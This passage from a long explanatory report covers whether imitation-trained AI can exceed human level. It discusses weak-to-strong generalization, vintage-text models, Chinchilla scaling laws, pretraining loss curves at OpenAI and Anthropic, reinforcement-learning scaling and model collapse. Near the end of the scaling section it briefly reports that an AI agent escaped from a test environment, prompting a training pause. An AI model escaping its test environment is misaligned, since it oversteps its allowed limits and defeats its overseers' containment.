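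The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play above that level. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player by more than random mistakes. They found that moves in the games up to 1500 varied less, in the positions common enough to compare, which fits this explanation. The network was also small and was not shown the board, which might have held it back. Zhang and colleagues claimed only that errors cancel out, and wrote that their results were no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

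Stronger teachers do not solve the problem by themselves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes ten chess networks, each trained further on the games of a single grandmaster. They scored only about 58 to 66 percent against Stockfish's lowest level, although a grandmaster would win nearly every game. The networks trained on the fewest games did worst. A game record also shows the grandmaster's moves but not the calculation behind them, so a network can learn a grandmaster's style without learning to play as well.

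### Gathering and combining knowledge

People mostly write about what they know, so a model can outperform the people it learned from even when it samples from their answers. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly and 30 percent of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse, so each scores 60 percent on an even mixture. If each of them writes 80 percent of the text in their own field, a model that samples will score 78 percent in both. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes the effect as answering questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist.

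He added that such a model will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. On some subjects, such as conspiracy theories, the people who write the most are the least accurate. If the doctor wrote 80 percent of the legal text and the lawyer 80 percent of the medical text, the model would score 42 percent, less than either of them.

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can surpass the experts it learns from, using experts who each knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly, and it did better the more the experts kept to their own subjects.

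A model can also combine facts that no single person knows. One person may know which village a novelist came from, and another which river runs through that village, but neither may be able to name the river near the novelist's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues gave a model with a billion parameters thousands of questions like this, each combining two facts held by different experts. The model could recall nearly all the separate facts, but when it had to answer immediately it was right only 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote down the intermediate step first, it was right more than 60 percent of the time. So a network that contains all the facts will not necessarily connect them, although reasoning at run time helps.

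Such connections could matter a lot in practice, since nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of what people have written. Cunningham's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which learned from only 35 million words of Catalan but could answer questions in Catalan using what it had learned from other languages. Some of those answers were presumably new to every Catalan speaker.

### When predicting is harder than writing

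Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. The online essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Someone writing the list can pick 43 and 47, multiply them and put 2,021 first. A network predicting what comes after 2,021 has to work out the factors. If the primes had 300 digits each, the list would still be easy to write, but no existing computer could predict it.

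The target of pretraining is therefore not capped at the writers' ability, but the network may not reach it. For example, a network that can't factor large numbers will spread its probability over the possible answers, which leaves some error in its predictions.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that essay, had made a similar point about Go in a 2018 post, which a forum commenter, Eli, quotes in his notes. Yudkowsky argued that imitating the nineteenth-century master Shusaku so well that a scholar could not tell the difference is harder than beating him. That may be true, but a network that imitated him perfectly would still lose as often as Shusaku did. Any extra ability the network had gained would help only if someone could get it to do something other than imitate.

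### Strong students and weak teachers

After pretraining, people correct a model's answers, and their mistakes might hold the model back. OpenAI researchers studied this problem because they expected that people would have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

Researchers trained a small model on a task with correct answers, then used it to label new examples. They trained one copy of a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and another copy on correct labels for comparison. If the small model scores 60 percent, the copy trained on its labels scores 75 and the copy trained on correct labels scores 90, then the copy trained on the small model's labels has recovered half of the gap between the other two.

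Students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, students recovered at least 20 percent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10 percent.

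The students could outperform their teachers because they already knew a lot from pretraining, so a flawed label mainly showed them which task to do. Burns and colleagues noted that with unlimited labels, a student should end up copying its teacher perfectly and so do no better. This partly happened in their experiments, where a student much stronger than its teacher often became more accurate at first and then less accurate as it learned the teacher's mistakes.

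They reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where those predictions disagreed with the labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. The method did not work everywhere. The research group EleutherAI later tried several variations, and only this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

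Later work has clarified which of its teacher's mistakes a student can overcome. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed simple image-style networks mathematically. They found that when data are plentiful, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can lose the gain if training continues. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a more general result for a simple kind of statistical model, in which the student can filter out the random part of its teacher's error but is limited by anything the teacher systematically lacks. To agree with the teacher, the student may even discard things it could have learned.

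The gain also depends on how similar the student and teacher are. A student that would score 60 percent alone can reach 75 percent by learning from a teacher that scores 70, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains by the two models knowing different things. The theory in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) likewise predicts that the gain shrinks as teacher and student become more alike. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to teach the student when to trust the weak teacher, and reports that this nearly eliminates the loss from weak labels.

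None of these students surpassed people. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their models had seen human-level work on such tasks during pretraining, which may have made the ability unusually easy to elicit. So the experiments make it unlikely that people's corrections would limit a model to their own level if it had already learned more from another source.

### Finding what nobody wrote down

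Text records facts about the world as well as people's opinions about it. Cunningham imagines a model trained on old astronomical observations. It would answer a question about where Venus will be on 16 June as an astronomer of the time would, but it might complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" by following a pattern in the data that no astronomer had noticed. In 2023 he knew of no clear case of a language model doing this.

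*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues have since tested this idea by giving a model the motions of many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something useful, but it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system instead of one law for all of them.

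Other researchers have trained "vintage" models on old text to see whether they can rediscover later ideas. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model only on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments that physicists could do at the time. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses when it was asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. That is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but Hla reports that the model failed in most cases and was often just imitating the style of old physics.

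In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, then showed it a few modern computer programs and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts per problem, it solved only problems that needed a single line of code or a small change to an example. Its best solution changed a plus sign to a minus in an example program that shifted each letter of a message five places along the alphabet, so that the new program reversed the shift. Results improved slowly with scale.

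These failures are weak evidence of a ceiling. The model had about one sixtieth as much text as was used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model, and much of it was full of scanning errors. Nearly all the physicists of 1911 also failed to discover general relativity. The successes are also hard to interpret, because later facts leak into the training text. For example, the model of Levine and colleagues had learned about the United Nations.

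Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can find statistical patterns and will be able to prove theorems from given premises, but are "structurally incapable" of inventing the premises of a new theory, as Einstein did with very few data. The failures of the small vintage models are consistent with this argument but do not prove it. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance, although the AI had built on ideas already in the literature. However, today's leading models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so their discoveries do not show what imitation alone can do.

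Whether imitation alone can surpass people depends on whom the model is compared with. Cunningham argues that an imitator that averages out people's errors and gathers their expertise can easily outperform the average person, and even the best single person over a range of questions. A model that did this across everything people do with their minds would arguably count as AI+, since nobody is an excellent lawyer, doctor and physicist at once. Beating the best specialist at each question is much harder, and averaging can't achieve it where specialists make the same mistake. The model would have to combine what different people know, notice patterns they missed, or use skills they have but cannot put into words.

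A model that produced a new idea in one of these ways would still need some means of recognising it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that discoveries are by definition absent from the training data, and shows that the plausible conjectures among which they lie also include falsehoods. Human text cannot always be used to separate the two, because nobody has yet written down which conjectures are true. The program AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, could use the rules to determine who had won.

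## What scaling experiments show about where improvement stops

If imitating people made networks level off near human level, this might show in their loss. Researchers have measured how loss falls as networks grow and learn from more text. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures for their best models.

### How a scaling experiment works

A very large network is usually too expensive to train more than once, so researchers train many small ones first. They keep the recipe the same, vary the number of parameters and the amount of text, and record each network's final loss. Then they fit a scaling law to the results and use it to plan the large one.

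A 2020 OpenAI study led by Jared Kaplan recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the network 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this advice, and most of the largest networks of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed the compute and varied the network size. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a network twice as large could learn from only half as much text. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size. With more compute, the best size and the best amount of text grew in about equal proportion.

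They traced the 2020 result partly to how the OpenAI team had estimated loss for small amounts of text. Training adjusts a model in large steps at first and smaller ones at the end. The OpenAI team took its figures from the middle of long runs, before the smaller steps, so it overestimated the loss that a shorter run would have reached.

The DeepMind team then tested its rule. It had trained its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, it trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla was more than four times larger than any network in the experiments behind the rule, so the rule held some way outside the range where the team had found it.

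The team summed up its results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A and B are constants, both a little over 400. The *size term*, A/N^0.34, is the loss due to a limited number of parameters, and the *data term*, B/D^0.28, is the loss due to limited training. E is the irreducible loss, which the team estimated at 1.69.

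At the research institute Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got different numbers. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early, and its paper had also rounded the exponents too coarsely. The new estimate was

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

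This version makes about 20 tokens per parameter the best ratio, which is what Chinchilla had used. The original formula implied about 70.

### What each improvement costs

Halving the size term in the original formula requires doubling N^0.34, which takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so halving both terms takes about 90 times the compute. In the re-estimate, halving both takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or about 49 times the compute.

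For Chinchilla, the re-estimated formula gives a total loss of 1.97, including about 0.08 each from the size term and the data term. Halving both terms would lower the loss to 1.90 and take about 3 × 10^25 operations. Halving them again would lower it to 1.86 and take about 1.4 × 10^27.

These are the diminishing returns that Thorstad worried about, but the curve does not bend at the point where a network surpasses the people who wrote its training text.

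Developers can also change how they train networks, which changes the constants. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much this had helped. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small networks on different combinations of the two. They compared the networks on ten fairly easy tests, because loss is hard to compare between networks trained on different text. The 2025 text gave the same performance as the 2019 text with a twelfth of the compute, and the 2025 recipe reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7.

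The two gains were mostly independent, so together they are equivalent to using about 44 times the compute, nearly enough to halve both terms once. But the networks were trained with at most 10^19 operations, almost 60,000 times fewer than Chinchilla. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large networks, because they have the capacity to learn more of everything.

### Why irreducible loss does not mark human level

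No amount of scaling takes a network's loss below E, but E measures how unpredictable the text is, not a ceiling that imitation imposes. The lowest possible loss is 0.69 per toss for any predictor if a file records the tosses of a fair coin, and close to zero if the file repeats the multiplication table.

Different collections of text therefore have different values of E. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to DeepMind's results on another collection of web pages and estimated E at about 1.87. Computer code is often more predictable than web pages. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that one of the company's models has a loss of about 0.76 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. That is far below E for web text, but it does not mean that the model has broken any limit.

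Pachocki prefers the term *perplexity*, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about two equally likely tokens.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. People are not perfect predictors, since a text such as a list of primes and their products can be harder to predict than to write. A network that reached E on all human text would therefore predict it better than any person, but the formula does not guarantee that any real network will reach E.

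In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reported an experiment in which people guessed passages of text one letter at a time while he counted their guesses. From the guesses they made when they could see the previous 100 letters, he estimated the unpredictability of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.97 nats per token is about 2.8 bits, or roughly 0.7 bits per character if a token averages four characters.

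The comparison is loose, because Shannon's passages contained only letters and spaces, and Chinchilla could see much more of the preceding text. But it suggests that by 2022 networks predicted text about as well as people, or better. Chinchilla still answered only 67.5 percent of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, so a network can match people at predicting text while falling well short of them at other tasks.

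The distance between real networks and E is also uncertain, because researchers estimate E by extending a curve beyond the networks they have trained. The two estimates from DeepMind's experiments, 1.69 and 1.82, differ by about 0.12, which is most of the 0.16 that separates Chinchilla from E in the re-estimated formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts loss poorly for networks larger than those used to fit it, and that its predictions get worse as the difference in size grows. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that usually has smaller errors, so the shape of the curve is also still open to revision.

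### Why a smooth curve hides abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are ordinary words. Suppose 100 tokens in a million are the decisive steps of mathematical proofs. If a network raises the probability it gives each of them from 1 percent to 50 percent, it now finds the step half the time, but its average loss falls by only 0.0004, which nobody would notice on a chart.

Small improvements also compound over long tasks, as they did for the planner who had to keep the right option at every step. A network that gets each step of a 100-step program right 97 percent of the time will finish about 5 percent of such programs without a mistake. At 99.9 percent it will finish 90 percent, even though the loss per step has fallen only from 0.03 to 0.001.

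*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. For example, two models might answer the same ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 51 percent every time, so it gets all ten right. The second gives the right answer 99 percent on nine questions and 40 percent on the tenth, so it gets nine right. The second model still has a much lower average loss, 0.10 against 0.67.

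Nobody can therefore predict from a loss curve when a given ability will arrive. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a summary of Pachocki's post. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He says he does not know what those capabilities will be, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

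### Did pretraining stop improving?

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Many readers took the reports as evidence that pretraining had reached its limit. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Figures the companies have since published show a stall. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss had hardly changed almost three years later, with GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but OpenAI's other models of the period stayed close to GPT-4. Anthropic's loss, which it measures on a different scale, stayed at 0.279 for three successive models released between June 2024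 and February 2025.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. By November 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. Anthropic's loss fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's figures.

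The stall may have had an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model that used two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured loss. OpenAI used a small sample of code, and recent models train on more code than earlier ones, so they might have improved more on code than on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 openly available models on code, web pages and other material, and found that the kind of text matters little. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, though Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*,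 Raschka (2026) accepts the curve at face value but would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. By the re-estimated formula, cutting both of Chinchilla's terms to a quarter would take more than 10^27 operations. Anthropic attributes most of its progress to better algorithms, so its researchers seem to have extended the method by changing the recipe, although the models remain opaque.

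### The supply of human text

Developers can make larger networks, but they cannot control how fast people write new text for training. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, with a likely range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

The largest K2-Horizon model learned from 15.1 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. By the re-estimated formula, training on 300 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many, would lower the data term from about 0.03 to 0.01. More text of the same kind would therefore reduce average loss only slightly, although a small change in the average can hide a large change in a rare skill.

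Developers are also using more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends for a network of a given size. A small network trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one with the same loss, and a company with millions of users saves more on running the model than the extra training costs. Patel and Han write that leading models train on up to 100 times more text than the rule recommends.

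If text runs short, developers can choose it more carefully or use machine-written text. Models trained on the unchecked output of earlier models can get worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. Patel and Han have not tested whether synthetic text can replace human text without this problem. They warn that if it cannot, pretraining would lose its main source of gains, but they know of no particular reason to expect that.

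### Scaling what comes after pretraining

While pretraining stalled, models kept getting more capable. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. 机器之心 reports these scores for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

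GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time account for most of the difference. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores lower than o1 and o3.

Ivanov estimated how much of the progress of openly available models came from outside pretraining. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. So a little over half of the progress would have continued even if prediction had not improved. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

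Reinforcement learning has scaling laws too. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how a model's success rate rises with training. The curves were S-shaped and approached a ceiling. In a simple case of their formula, a model that starts at 20 percent, has a ceiling of 60 percent and reaches 40 percent after 1,000 GPU-hours would reach about 56 percent after 10,000 hours and 59.6 percent after 100,000.

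Such a ceiling applies to one network, one training method and one set of tasks. It has no fixed relation to human performance, and it can change when developers start from a better network. But if nothing else changes, training for longer will eventually stop helping.

Ord's 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* used charts that OpenAI had published for o1 to compare two ways of improving a model. Raising its score on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 percent took roughly 100 times more run-time compute. Getting the same gain through more reinforcement learning would have taken roughly 10,000 times more compute. Ord expected progress to become expensive once reinforcement learning was no longer a small part of the budget. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by 9 percent if it starts at 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining, but makes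 the total 5.5 times larger if it starts out equal to pretraining.

Later results do not show whether Ord was right about reinforcement learning, because pretraining began improving again a few months after he wrote. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress sped up once at OpenAI in 2024 and once at Anthropic in late 2025, each time by a factor of about two, and that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the method permanently raised each company's rate of progress but did not make that rate keep rising.

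The prediction loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster in 2026, but improvement in their capability scores did not speed up as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis about a possible reason, which is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that predicts better might gain less from thinking longer.

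### Prediction as a yardstick

These figures became public because of a dispute over how to limit AI. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed people and raise the limit only when they can show that their safeguards are adequate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the measure and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be.

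Pachocki had argued for perplexity a week earlier, saying that the many techniques developers apply to a model mostly harness intelligence it gains by learning to predict a very large body of text.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected to relying on loss as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so a limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Companies could also easily make their loss look worse, because customers do not pay for low loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be highly capable. A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards small networks with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks would be harder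 to keep safe.

Scores are also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token even if its models are no better at prediction.

To set a limit on how far AI could exceed people, we need to know where human ability falls on the scale, and loss doesn't tell us that. The published curves show only models. Shannon's method could be used to score people at predicting text, but networks had probably passed that score by 2022, long before anyone thought they surpassed people in general.

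Even so, the curves would show if pretraining stopped improving, as long as companies kept trying to improve it. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's unreleased model is only about two and a half months from a loss of 0.70. But OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and Anthropic announced in November that it would delay its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks to work on safety. In Chalmers's terms, such pauses are defeaters, so a flat stretch they caused would not count against the extension premise.

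## Models trained on their own unchecked output

If human text runs short, a developer can train a new model on text written by an existing one, then use the new model's text to train the next. Models trained this way often get worse, a problem called model collapse, so repeating the process is not a reliable way to keep improving them.

### A bell curve that copies itself

The effect appears even without a neural network. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 men and fits a bell curve to them. This means estimating two numbers, the average and the variance (the average squared distance from the average). They then discard the measurements, draw 100 new heights at random from the curve, fit a second curve to those, and repeat.

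When each round fits a new curve to n samples from the previous one, the new curve's expected variance is (1 − 1/n) times the previous curve's. It shrinks because distances are measured from the sample's average, which lies at the centre of the sample and usually a little off the centre of the previous curve, so they come out slightly too small. With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1 percent each round, and after 100 rounds about 37 percent (0.99^100) is left.

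This hardly changes the middle of the curve but leaves very little at its ends. If the men averaged 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, about one in 740 would be taller than 196 centimetres. If the variance fell to 37 percent of its original value and the average stayed the same, only about one in three million would be. The average also drifts, because each new sample's average differs slightly from the last, and after 100 rounds it is typically five or six centimetres from its starting value.

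Statisticians can correct the shrinkage by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. The variance averaged over many runs then stays the same, but only because a few runs end up with very wide curves. In a typical run, the variance still falls to about 36 percent of its starting value after 100 rounds, compared with about 13 percent without the correction. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters, since nobody can afford to train many sequences of large models and average them.

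Words and facts can disappear. Suppose a fact appears in one of 1,000 sentences, and each model writes 1,000 sentences for the next one to learn from. The chance that none of the new sentences contains the fact is 37 percent, and if none does, no later model can recover it. After five rounds, the chance that the fact is gone is about 73 percent. A fact that appears in 100 of the 1,000 sentences typically gains or loses about ten sentences a round, so it usually lasts much longer.

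The loss of rare cases matters for getting beyond human level because the best human work is rare. Few people write original proofs, for example, so a model repeatedly trained on its own unchecked output would tend to lose what distinguishes the best mathematicians from everyone else.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Position* that in this kind of model, the expected number of rounds until only one item is left grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Since there may be a quadrillion tokens of public text, they concluded that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a fact that appears only once has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the next round, however large the dataset is.

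### The founding experiments

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. The researchers further trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a replacement for that text, the researchers trained the next model on the replacement, and so on for nine generations. Asked to continue a passage about church towers, the last model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

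According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the models' perplexity on real text rose at first, then fell back and leveled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above that of the first model. That is an increase in loss of about 0.12 to 0.41. This is a large setback, since GPT-4's loss was only about 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, though OpenAI measured those losses on code.

Sampling is only one source of error in a real network. The network may also be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the network's best possible parameters. Shumailov and colleagues distinguished early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when it blends different kinds of data.

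Sina Alemohammad and colleagues studied image generators in 2023 and named the problem "model autophagy disorder", or MAD, after mad cow disease. They compared three training loops. One used only images from the previous model, another added such images to a fixed set of real ones, and the third brought in fresh real images every round. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the loop with fresh real images avoided decline. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) reports a later test over five generations, on handwritten digits and photographs of faces, in which fresh real images only partly prevented the decline.

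Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues concluded that collapse generally persists "as long as the fraction of training data which is synthetic does not vanish". Even a small share of synthetic data would therefore do harm if it stayed constant as the dataset grew.

A small synthetic share can stop a model from improving without making it useless, as the bell curve shows. Suppose 99 percent of the samples come from the right curve and 1 percent from a curve whose average is one standard deviation too high. The fitted average will then be about 0.01 standard deviations too high, no matter how many samples there are. With 10,000 samples the random error is also about 0.01 standard deviations, so more data hardly helps. For heights, though, the lasting error is less than a millimetre.

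Such a plateau would still matter to a developer who relied on scaling. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that earlier studies found larger models and datasets can amplify collapse.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues threw away the old data after every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers keep it.

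Researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version, the next model learned only from the new stories, and in the other, from those and all the earlier ones. Every model started from scratch.

When new stories replaced old ones, the loss on the original kind of story rose each round for every size of model, and by the eighth round one model wrote about "Grandma's possibilitant". When new stories were added to the old ones instead, the loss stayed level or fell. Part of this advantage came from having more data, so the team also trained models on all-synthetic collections that grew just as fast. Those models still got worse, but more slowly than with replacement.

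The team explained the difference with a linear model, which predicts a number by multiplying each of several inputs by a weight and adding the results. Let c be the error of the first model, trained on real data. If each round's data replace the last, the expected error after n rounds is

c × n

because every round adds a fresh helping of noise. If the data accumulate, it is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

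If each round's data are added to the earlier data, the newest make up only 1/i of the total by round i, so their noise moves the fitted weights 1/i as far. The error is squared, so round i adds 1/i² as much error as the first round. The total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first round's error. If each round instead replaces the old data with a larger, fully synthetic set, round i adds 1/i as much, and the total grows slowly without limit.

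| Rounds | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. Accumulation keeps the error from growing out of control, but in this theory no later model is better than the first. The small improvements in the story experiment may have come from longer training, since a bigger collection meant more training steps.

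The experiments had other limits. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. In a test with 200,000 photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly when the images accumulated. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but lost glasses and other accessories. The bell curve would lead us to expect these rarer details to disappear first.

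Developers may also be unable to train on all the data that accumulates. If they train each model on a fixed-size sample of it, the loss seems to stabilise, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it must.

### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers mean any rise in error above that of a model trained on real data. Others mean error that grows without limit, a loss of variety, or output unlike anything in the real data. The 1.64 in the linear model counts as collapse if any rise in error does, but not if the error has to grow without limit.

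Alemohammad's team trained a generator of face images whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off in the same chart as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Researchers still define collapse differently, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites at least eight definitions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the worst results depend on an unrealistic assumption, that earlier data is deleted after each model is trained. In practice, synthetic text accumulates on the web beside human text, and Meta's training collections grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third. The researchers expect no catastrophic rise in error, but they expect models to lose some rare data, and they don't know how much. Schaeffer helped lead the accumulation experiments,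 so he is not a neutral judge, but his objection to the deletion assumption is hard to dispute.

The evidence since then supports their view that a catastrophe is unlikely. The loss of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fell quickly in 2026, when much of the text on the web was already machine-written, and the K2 Team deliberately generated trillions of tokens for pretraining. But these companies choose their data carefully, so their success doesn't show that unchecked output is harmless. Average loss could also fall even if models lost rare skills.

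Recent theory has concentrated on what keeps a model stable when it trains repeatedly on its own output. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a random walk away from the truth. With a fixed number of samples per round, the model can drift without limit, and earlier work showed that the number of samples must grow faster than the number of rounds to contain the drift. Han and colleagues instead train a filter on samples labelled good or bad, and the filter pulls the model back toward the truth. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. A model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources.

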